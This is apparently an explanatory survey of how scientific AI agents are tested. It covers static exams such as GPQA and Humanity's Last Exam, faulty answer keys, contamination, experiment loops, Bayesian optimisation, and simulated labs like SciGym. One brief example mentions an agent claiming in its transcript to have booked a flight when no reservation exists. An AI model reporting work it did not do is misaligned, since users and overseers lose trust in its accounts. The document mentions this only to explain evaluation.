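# Question-Answering Exams and Experiment Loops as Tests of Scientific AI Agents

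## Two ways to test an AI agent on science

There are two main ways to test an AI's scientific ability. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The model answers each question once and gets no feedback along the way. An interactive environment is a simulated or real system that returns an observation after each action an agent takes. For years nearly all tests of AI on science were static benchmarks, and the number of interactive environments has grown quickly only as models have learned to use tools.

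A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can answer "Does copper conduct electricity?" from what it has read. It can't have read whether a particular unlabelled metal rod conducts, so it has to connect the rod in a circuit with a battery, some wire and a light bulb, and see whether the bulb lights. If the bulb stays dark, it has to put a piece of copper in the rod's place to rule out a flat battery. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) found that the models of that time handled the known material easily but struggled with the unknown one. A right answer about copper shows prior knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. It may also come from contamination, where the test's own answers have leaked into the training data.

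An agent is a language model inside a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *AutoSciBench*, a plain model answers from its prompt and training, while an agent has to fetch missing information from data, tools or an environment. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools and memory and returns each result to it. In *EurekaBench*, a benchmark of scientific problems, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude models in the Claude Code harness, GPT models in Codex, and models with downloadable weights in OpenHands. Each run had one graphics processor and was limited to 1,000 iterations and four hours.

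A score from such a run depends on the model, the harness and the budget. Lorup (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same 84 problems from *Openhagen Worlds*, a suite of simulated puzzles and laboratories, under two settings. The model solved 32 at its default reasoning effort, with at most 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per call, and 57 at maximum effort, with up to 393,216 tokens per call.

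### The experiment loop

Geng and colleagues represent a task as a description, initial observations, an environment and a scoring function. With added symbols for the hidden mechanism and the budget, this scheme fits most interactive science tests. The right-hand column applies it to one of Lorup's easiest puzzles, in which exactly one of 32 samples carries a contaminant.

| Part | Symbol | In the contaminated-sample puzzle |
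|---|---|---|
| Hidden mechanism | θ | Which sample carries the contaminant |
| Task description and first observation | x, o₁ | The sample labels and the rules |
| Action | aₜ | Pool some samples and test the pool |
| Observation | oₜ₊₁ | Positive or negative |
| History | hₜ = (x, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) | Every pool so far, with its result |
| Budget | B | Five tests |
| Final submission | M | One sample label |
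| Score | R(M, θ) | 1 for the right label, otherwise 0 |

At step t, the agent reads the history hₜ and picks an action aₜ. The environment computes the observation oₜ₊₁ from the hidden mechanism, the action and, in many tests, the effects of earlier actions on the system. The action and observation become part of the history, and the action uses up some of the budget. The loop ends when the agent submits M or the budget runs out. A static benchmark is the special case with no actions, where M depends on x alone. Wang and colleagues call this structure by its standard name, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change a state that the decision-maker sees only in part.

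Five tests are enough to find the one positive sample among 32 only if each test halves the remaining candidates, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In Lorup's illustration, a pool of samples 1 to 16 comes back negative, 17 to 24 positive, 17 to 20 negative, 21 and 22 positive, and 21 alone negative, so the answer is 22. An agent that knows exactly what a pooled test is may still test five samples one at a time and then guess, which gives the right answer only 6 times in 32, or 19%.

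A program can mark this puzzle because there is one right label. Marking open scientific problems takes more than checking a label. Geng and colleagues require a written explanation, a program that makes predictions and a log of the experiments. They run the program on a held-out test of cases the agent never saw, and have model judges (language models acting as graders) assess the explanation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates a run's transcript, the full record of outputs and tool calls, from its outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

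### Choosing evidence, carrying errors and stopping

In an experiment loop, the agent must choose what evidence to collect, which is a separate skill from interpreting it. Lorup separated the two skills using a scripted solver that ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and then analysed the readings as well as possible. The solver succeeded 98–100% of the time on puzzles about telling rival mechanisms apart, so the difficulty there is in the analysis. It succeeded only 2–28% of the time on puzzles about a hidden rule over number triples, because a fixed sequence seldom includes the triples needed to identify the rule.

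Letting an agent choose its own experiments can also lower its score. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same law-finding tasks with no data, with a preset batch of observations, or with experiments they chose themselves. One group of tasks used laws from papers of April to September 2026, altered so that remembering the original would mislead, and offered no candidate formulas. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact altered law in 9.7% of runs with four preset observations and in 16.7% with its own experiments, while GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from 72 runs, so Astra's gain is only five runs. Some of that gain may come from having more data, because the self-directed runs had no preset limit of four observations.

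On a looser standard that required only predictions within a tolerance, Astra solved 65.3% of these tasks when given eight preset observations. When it chose its own observations, it had solved 30.6% by the eighth query. Success stayed near zero for the first two queries and rose mainly after the fourth. An agent that starts with no observations spends its early experiments finding out where to look, and if it is allowed only a few, it may run out before it can use what it learned.

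Mistakes also carry forward in an investigation. A wrong reading at one step shapes every experiment after it, whereas a wrong answer on an exam doesn't affect the next question. Kim and colleagues give a reason such mistakes survive in science in particular. A coding agent often gets an error message when something breaks, but an intermediate result in a scientific analysis is indirect evidence, and a faulty analysis can produce a plausible number as easily as a sound analysis can.

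Lorup's longer tasks chain several questions about one hidden system. Under the 16,384-token limit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered the first question correctly in 81–85% of the chains it finished, but the eighth in only 38%. Of 203 finished five-question chains with at least one wrong answer, 103 first went wrong at question one or two. Bad premises from earlier answers explain only part of the decline, because in the eight-question chains older records also drop out of view, and the agent can use them only if it wrote them down. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes another cause, "self-conditioning", in which errors already in the history make new errors more likely. The paper reports a reading of failed runs by agents from 2025 or earlier on three general benchmarks, in which roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, appeared to fit this pattern. The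 paper includes the caveat that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

Unlike an exam, an experiment loop also makes the agent decide when to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, LongCat-2.0, Kimi K2.7, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of runs the agent itself ended the work, at a median of 32% of the budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a piece of work, whatever its score. Other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept going gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. These are engineering tasks, not laboratory science, but the same decision arises whenever an agent has budget left after its first respectable answer.

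### Raising a number and explaining it

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, which is the share of the possible product that a reaction produces. Numerical optimisation searches for it by trying temperatures, recording the yields and moving towards the temperatures with higher yields. The result is a number, such as 90 °C, and finding it doesn't require explaining why that temperature works best.

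Domain reasoning means using and testing ideas about how the system works. For example, yield may fall above 90 °C because the product breaks down in the heat, or because the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction, fails before the reaction finishes. Both explanations fit the same curve of final yield against temperature, so measuring more points on that curve will not separate them. A run at 110 °C with a sample taken every few minutes could. If the product breaks down, the yield will climb and then drop. If the catalyst fails, the yield will climb and level off with starting material left over. This run is unlikely to beat the best yield so far, so an agent trying only to find a higher yield would have no reason to do it. But the result would help the agent choose what to try next. If the product breaks down, it can stop hot reactions early. If the catalyst fails, it can add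 more catalyst or use one that withstands heat better.

The two activities overlap. A chemist who knows that the product breaks down at high temperatures can skip the hottest ones and reach 90 °C in fewer runs. But a search can also reach 90 °C without any explanation, so someone who sees only a yield of 90% can't tell how the agent reached it.

Tasks differ in how far an agent can progress by simply pursuing better results. When the chemist's agent tries a temperature, it observes the quantity it is trying to raise, so it learns at once whether it is doing better. In the contaminated-sample puzzle, a positive result is no better than a negative one, so the agent has to work out what the results imply about the hidden mechanism.

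The time and money each test takes also matter. Where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, as in mathematics or program search, generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates works well. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Search under those conditions has to get as much information as possible from each test.

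### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the usual statistical method for that situation, and researchers often compare language models that pick experiments against it. It fits a model to the scores from past trials, then chooses the next trial using the model's predicted scores and their uncertainty. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to problems with up to about 20 adjustable inputs and a few hundred trials at most.

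1. Run a few initial trials spread over the range of inputs.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the real system. For every untried input it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how unsure the prediction is.
3. Use an acquisition function, a formula that turns μ and σ into one number for the worth of a trial, and find the input where that number is highest.
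4. Run the trial there, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, return the best input tried, or the one with the highest predicted score.

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar scores. Take an invented case with one trial so far, at 80 °C, which gave a yield of 70. Before that trial the model expected a yield of 60 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10. For another temperature whose yield has correlation ρ with the yield at 80 °C, the updated prediction is

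μ = 60 + ρ(70 − 60), σ = 10√(1 − ρ²).

For candidate A, at 82 °C, the correlation might be 0.995, which gives a mean of about 70 and a standard deviation of about 1. For candidate B, at 100 °C, the correlation might be 0.6, which gives a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 8. The model's prediction for A has very little uncertainty because A is almost the same as the experiment already done.

The commonest acquisition function is expected improvement. Let b be the best result so far. A trial that scores f improves on it by f − b if f is higher, and by zero otherwise, because the old best remains available. Averaging this improvement over the surrogate's bell curve gives

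EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

For A, with μ = 70, σ = 1 and b = 70, z is 0, so the first term is 0 and EI = 1 × 0.399, or about 0.40. For B, with μ = 66 and σ = 8, z is −0.5, and EI = (−4 × 0.309) + (8 × 0.352), or about 1.58. The method therefore tries B next, although its predicted yield is four points lower. B has only a 31% chance of beating 70, against 50% for A, but if it does, it would beat 70 by about five points on average, compared with less than one for A.

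This is the trade-off between exploration, testing where the model's predictions are uncertain, and exploitation, testing where it already predicts a good score. A greedy rule based only on the mean would pick A. Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of two, it gives A 72 and B 82, so it also picks B. Expected improvement accounts for only the next trial. Frazier notes that it is optimal when exactly one trial remains, but not obviously optimal when there are more.

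The calculation doesn't use any knowledge of chemistry. A chemist who believed that the product breaks down at 100 °C would have skipped B, which would have meant missing a promising trial if the belief was wrong. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps a language model, using seven datasets with budgets of 30 to 100 experiments. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, with and without chemical information in the prompt. The average benefit of the information was equivalent to about one batch of experiments, but the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, so there may be no benefit.

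No set-up of the models beat the best statistical method on average across the datasets. This was a demanding comparison because Akke and colleagues used statistical models that other researchers had mostly tuned for these datasets, and compared against the best-performing version for each dataset. They also used Bayesian optimisation as a reference for behaviour, without claiming that it is the best possible policy.

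## Science exams and what their scores leave out

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is one of the most widely used static benchmarks in science. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023 with 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each field wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted use of the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. The experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

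In a sample question from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a benchmarking company's results page, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The solver has to pick the energy difference that would make them clearly distinguishable: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of about ħ/τ, where ħ is a physical constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived state has a spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. The solver needs to know the principle and do one division. A short program finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key.

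Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Experts scored 65% on the full set, but people often compare that figure with Diamond scores. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond. That score isn't a clean human baseline either, because the experts' answers helped decide which questions went into the subset.

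GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. In Vals AI's runs, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%, o1 73%, GPT-5 86% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 95.45%. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent results page.

At this level the test is saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them. The top ten models in Vals AI's table are within 2.3 percentage points of one another, a difference of four or five questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because of this saturation.

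Some of the remaining errors may also come from faulty questions. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid. That would be about 16 questions, while the best models miss only seven to nine. If the estimate is right, these models match the key on some faulty questions, perhaps because they make the same mistake as the question's writer. The last few points of their scores would then partly measure agreement with the writers.

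A score near 95% also applies only to this set of questions. On a newer set in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 69.5% on multiple-choice questions and 56.9% on open-ended ones. Listed options help because a solver can rule some out, but the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer keys

As AI models neared the maximum scores on older tests, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors built a harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Mathematics makes up 41%, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

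The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, answered incorrectly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. Partly because of this filter, scores at launch were low. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. Scores have since risen, and AI Stats, a site that collects scores reported by developers, lists 64.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That run used tools, which the launch runs did not have.

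The filter also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gave the true answer was marked wrong and the question went through. Suppose, in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 submissions, 50 have wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive too, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers had to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each worked solution.

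In 2025 FutureHouse, a developer of AI research agents, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure was 25% when they counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to. For the exam as a whole, they estimated 15.4% from a sample of 200 questions.

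The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI argue that one reviewer's objection isn't enough to reject a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the official answer. Other answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience. These are fair reasons to use several reviewers, but outsiders cannot check answers that rest on personal experience.

In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, because some revisions concerned only the worked solution, which isn't scored. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, they judged 38% of the answers invalid. In chemistry, they judged about 67% of the answers valid and the rest invalid or uncertain. One chemistry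 question gave incorrect molecular masses for a complex of proteins and lipids, so its equation had no solution.

Zhai and colleagues then tested the same models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, averaging five runs:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
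| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Correcting the faulty questions raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points and did not change the models' ranking. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because language models helped propose and check the corrections, although human experts made the final decisions.

GPQA's more careful checking did not remove all errors either. Following GPQA's original method, Vals AI shows models worked examples before the real question. One concerns a titration, in which a chemist adds a solution of known strength until a reaction is complete. The printed solution gives 25 ml as the volume of permanganate, at 0.02 moles per litre, needed to react with 10 ml of dissolved iron at 0.1 moles per litre. But each unit of permanganate reacts with five of iron, so the right volume is 10 ml and the option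 marked correct is wrong.

### Contamination

Contamination can make scores too high. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, distinguishes contamination through training data from contamination through retrieval, where a system with web access finds the answer during the test. Using only questions that appeared after a model's training ended addresses contamination through training data but does not prevent retrieval. Masking names and restricting web access can limit retrieval, but parts of an answer may still have spread through forum posts, lecture slides and recordings of talks.

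Humanity's Last Exam includes precautions against models looking up answers and against developers training on its questions. Models were tested with and without web search. Each question that a model answered correctly only with search was checked by hand, and removed if its answer was easy to find. The exam also has a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, its developer may have trained on the public ones, deliberately or not. The results list models released after the exam separately, because their developers could have seen the questions.

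Abram describes a dilemma for anyone who writes new questions. If someone has already solved the problem, a model may find the solution, and if nobody has, the examiner may have no answer to mark against. Examiners can use a program to generate problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. They can also alter a known problem so that looking up the original gives the wrong answer, as Zhao and colleagues did with the physical laws in SciGame.

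### Questions tied to whole projects

A test with correct answer keys and no leaked questions can still measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) directly compared exam scores with success at research. They broke research projects into 43 scenarios, which are recurring tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions for them: 486 on materials, 276 on chemistry, 200 on biology and 163 on physics.

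Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions. The best scores were 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.75 in materials and 0.60 in physics (both GPT-5). GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. Some of the gap between this score and the others comes from scenarios that human experts couldn't handle without software either, such as working out the spin state of a metal atom from a molecule's structure alone.

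The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data, a routine task for chemists.

Song and colleagues then ran eight projects in a loop. In each round, the model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, often by changing or combining earlier ones. A program scores the candidates, and the harness keeps the best for the next round. The loop ends when the search converges or reaches the limit on scorings. They ran all eight projects with only four models because of the cost: GPT-5, GPT-5-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

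Question scores and project results usually agreed, with two clear exceptions:

| Project | Related question scores | Project result |
|---|---|---|
| Improving organic molecules | High | Strong |
| Finding equations that fit data | High | Strong |
| Finding the lowest-energy state of a magnetic system (the Ising model) | Low | Only DeepSeek-R1 beat a standard search method |
| Designing metal complexes | Low | Strong |
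| Planning multi-step syntheses | High | Weak |

A metal complex is a metal atom with other molecules, called ligands, bound to it. The models had to search 1.37 million complexes for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field shifts its electrons. No model had done well on the questions about metal complexes, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best complex within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have had less than a 0.01% chance of including it.

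Song and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't strictly need exact knowledge of how structure determines properties if it can tell which direction leads to better results. This fits the results, but there are other explanations. The questions were about oxidation states, spin states and redox potentials, so a model could do badly on them and still know what makes a complex polarisable. The two scenarios concerned also had only 18 questions in total. The project score was the best value found, which doesn't show how a model reached it.

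In the synthesis project, the models did well on questions about single reactions but often failed to produce valid complete routes, and did no better than traditional software. GPT-4o, which the team added for this project, did best of the language models although it was older than the others. Several newer models wrote more invalid molecular formulas when they had to fit them into a route, and one invalid step can invalidate the whole route.

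Eight projects and four models, all run with one search strategy, are too few to establish how well question scores predict project success in general, but they do show that a model can score well on the questions and fail at the project, or score poorly and succeed.

### What a single answer cannot record

Suppose a chemist carries out the titration from the GPQA example. The calculation gives 10 ml of permanganate, but the iron is used up after only 7 ml. Air may have already oxidised some of the iron, or the permanganate may be stronger than labelled. The chemist now has to make several decisions that an exam question on the same titration would not involve.

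| Part of the investigation | What the chemist might do |
|---|---|
| Responding to a surprise | Look for the cause of the 7 ml instead of writing down the expected 10 ml |
| Choosing a measurement | Test the permanganate on a known amount of fresh iron, which separates the two explanations |
| Recovering from an error | Find that the permanganate was too strong and recalculate the earlier results that relied on it |
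| Spending a budget | Decide how much of the remaining iron solution to use on checks |
| Stopping | Finish when repeated titrations agree closely enough for the purpose |

In the exam version, the question supplies the method and the numbers, nothing unexpected happens, and the task ends with the first answer. Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that a high score alone would not show that a model can do research autonomously.

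Running a model in a loop doesn't automatically test these abilities either. In Song and colleagues' projects, the model chose which candidates to propose, but the harness controlled which ones survived and when the loop stopped, and the scoring method was fixed.

### Why small error rates need not add up

A common argument for distrusting exam scores is that small error rates add up over long tasks. If a project takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95, close to the best GPQA scores, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On this reasoning, a model that does very well in an exam would fail at nearly two projects in three.

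The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if every error is final. An agent that sees the results of its actions can notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its chance of getting through each step becomes 0.95 + 0.05r. If it repairs half of its errors, that chance is 0.975, and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 0.60. If it repairs four in five, the chances are 0.99 per step and 0.82 overall.

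Success can also fall below 0.36. The calculation treats errors as independent, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. The calculation also assumes that every step is equally difficult. If a model always succeeds at 19 of the steps and always fails at the other, its average is still 0.95, but it never finishes the project. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on one kind of chemistry question and 0.23 on another, so large differences between steps are realistic.

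Multiplying exam scores can't give a project success rate, because the scores don't measure the share of errors that the agent repairs. Measuring that share requires a test in which the agent sees the consequences of its mistakes.

### The case for exams

Exams remain useful because they are cheap. At the prices and token counts Vals AI lists, one pass through GPQA Diamond costs at most about $18 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about $2.30 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 91.67%. By contrast, a single EurekaBench run can occupy a graphics processor for four hours. A researcher with a small budget can test dozens of models on an exam several times, but can seldom do the same with long experiments.

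Others can also repeat the measurement. Epoch AI ran GPQA itself and got scores that closely matched those reported by developers. Its scores had a standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, of about 2 to 3 percentage points. Marking against an answer key also avoids arguments over whether an explanation deserves full credit.

Anyone repeating an exam still needs to know which system answered. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its overall index on Claude Fable 5 in June, a safety mechanism sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

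Faulty items occur in hands-on tests as well as exams. OpenAI's automated review of SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents modify real software, flagged 200 of 731 tasks as broken. A wrong answer in an exam key is often easier to find and correct than a fault in an environment with many files and hidden checks.

Exams can also test knowledge separately from other skills. When an agent fails to identify a compound in a simulated laboratory, it may not know how to read the spectrum, or it may have chosen the wrong instrument, lost its notes or run out of budget. Giving the model the spectrum in a single question rules out the other explanations. GPT-5 scored 0.23 on such questions, so chemists should not rely on that model to read spectra without checking its answers.

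## Simulated laboratories with a hidden mechanism

In a simulated laboratory, a computer model replaces the system under study. The designers know the hidden mechanism, so they can check the agent's explanation against it, which is rarely possible in a real laboratory.

A clear example is SciGym, which Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. Its systems are networks of biological reactions, such as those a cell uses to pass on a signal. They come from BioModels, a public collection of mathematical models from published research. The team started with 1,096 models and kept 350. Of these, 137 are small, with at most about ten reactions, while the largest has about 400.

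For each task, the team removes every reaction from the model. The agent sees the substances and their starting concentrations, and has to work out the missing reactions. It has up to 20 rounds, and in each it can run an experiment, write Python code to analyse the data, or do both. An experiment either runs the system as it is or changes the starting concentrations of chosen substances. Each experiment returns the concentration of every substance over time, with no measurement error.

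### One task from first experiment to submission

Duan and colleagues explain their format with a textbook reaction. An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex ES, which either falls apart again or releases a product P:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The hypothetical steps below show how an agent could recover this mechanism. The system starts with 0.5 micromoles per litre of enzyme, 1 of substrate and none of the other two.

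1. **Run the system unchanged.** The substrate falls to 0 and the product rises to 1, while the free enzyme drops and then returns to 0.5. E + ES always adds up to 0.5, and S + ES + P always adds up to 1. This suggests that the complex contains one enzyme and one substrate, and that each substrate becomes one product.
2. **Start with 0.5 of the complex and nothing else.** Substrate appears at 0.1 per second and product at 0.05, so the complex breaks up in both ways. Dividing by 0.5 gives the two rate constants, 0.2 and 0.1 per second.
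3. **Start with only enzyme and product.** Nothing changes, so the product doesn't turn back into substrate.
4. **Double the enzyme in the original mixture.** The substrate's initial rate of fall doubles from 0.5 to 1 per second, so binding is proportional to the amount of enzyme.
5. **Submit.** The agent writes the two reactions into the model, simulates it, checks the curves against all four experiments and hands it in.

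Some reactions also have a modifier, a substance that changes their speed without being used up. In another of the team's examples, S1 turns into S2 at a rate of 0.1 × S1 × M, and the modifier M stays at 5. An agent that overlooks M can write the rate as 0.5 × S1 and match the unchanged run perfectly. But if M starts at 10, the real reaction goes twice as fast as the agent's model predicts. The agent can discover its error only by changing M.

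### How SciGym scores the submitted model

One score compares the submitted reactions with the removed ones. A submitted reaction matches a removed one if both have the same reactants and products and, in a stricter version, the same modifiers. Precision is the share of submitted reactions that are right, recall is the share of removed reactions the agent found, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that submits three reactions for the enzyme task, one of them right, has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4. A looser score counts each correct link between two substances.

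Another score, the trajectory error, compares the submitted model's concentration curves with the true ones. It is the average of |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|) over time and all substances, where y is the true concentration and ŷ the predicted one. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and a prediction of twice the true value gives 0.33. Duan and colleagues also calculate this error after randomly changing the starting concentrations, to see whether the model works under new conditions.

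They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the 137 small systems:

| Model | Trajectory error (lower is better) | F1, ignoring modifiers | F1, with modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

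Even the best error, 0.32, is what a model would get if every predicted concentration were wrong by a factor of about two. Larger networks were harder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, whose error rose from about 0.1 on systems with two reactions to 0.55 on systems with ten. Modifiers were the hardest part to find. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 44% of the links between reactants and products, but only 4% of those between reactants and modifiers.

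All six models did better with experiments than with a similar prompt and no experiments. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models learned from their results. However, the models also had no coding tools in the runs without experiments, so some of the gain may have come from those tools. Larger changes to the starting concentrations also led to larger errors, which suggests the models had partly fitted the curves they saw without finding the mechanism behind them.

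A model can match a system's curves closely without identifying the correct reactions. On one system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a trajectory error of only 0.0002, yet none of the six models recovered a single reaction. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.20 against 0.29) but a much lower F1 (0.20 against 0.62, ignoring modifiers). Different sets of reactions can produce nearly the same curves, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that changing starting concentrations can't always reveal the whole system. The scoring also gives no credit for a reaction with one wrong product.

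These scores are for older models. A newer discovery benchmark, *Unsatz* (2026), tested nine agents on 80 worlds in 20 domains. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. DeepSeek and Kimi solved about a third as many worlds as Astra but used 90% of their budgets on average, close to Astra's 93%, so their lower scores weren't simply due to stopping early. The tasks differ from SciGym's, so these results don't show how current models would score on SciGym.

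### Earlier environments

ScienceWorld (2022) is a text simulation of ten connected locations in which agents carry out 30 kinds of school science task. Wang and colleagues found that agents did badly at testing whether materials conduct electricity, even when the materials were known. The best agent scored 0.07 out of 1 on named objects, such as a metal fork, and 0.20 on unnamed substances. The other four scored 0.05 or less on each. The agents had so much trouble with basics such as finding their way around that they rarely got far enough for their knowledge of materials to help.

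Across all 30 tasks, the best agent averaged only 0.17. It was a small network with 1.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that had learned by trial and error in the simulation. Two language models with 11 billion parameters, trained on recorded solutions, averaged 0.08. Researchers still use ScienceWorld, but *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the uncertainty in ScienceWorld's tasks as limited to where objects are. Agents mostly apply known science and have few hidden rules to discover.

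*DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is built around hidden rules. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes, from dating ancient objects to launching a rocket. In one task, the agent has to start a reactor by setting its crystals to the right frequency, which follows a hidden formula: 96 times a density reading plus 102. The agent receives separate scores for starting the reactor, carrying out relevant steps such as measuring each crystal, and stating the formula. GPT-4o grades the stated formula from the agent's notes.

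The 11 human scientists who tried the harder tasks completed 66% of them on average but found only 55% of the required explanations. Some used brute force when they got stuck, such as trying one frequency after another instead of working out the formula.

The agents, all built on GPT-4o, did much worse. The agent with the best completion rate finished 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest. On a medium-difficulty task about growing plants, it succeeded in three of five runs without ever stating the rule for which nutrients the plants needed. On the easiest reactor task, it scored 40% for explanation but never started the reactor. Some failures had little to do with science, since in a separate check the same agent moved through doors in only one of five runs.

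### Expected information gain

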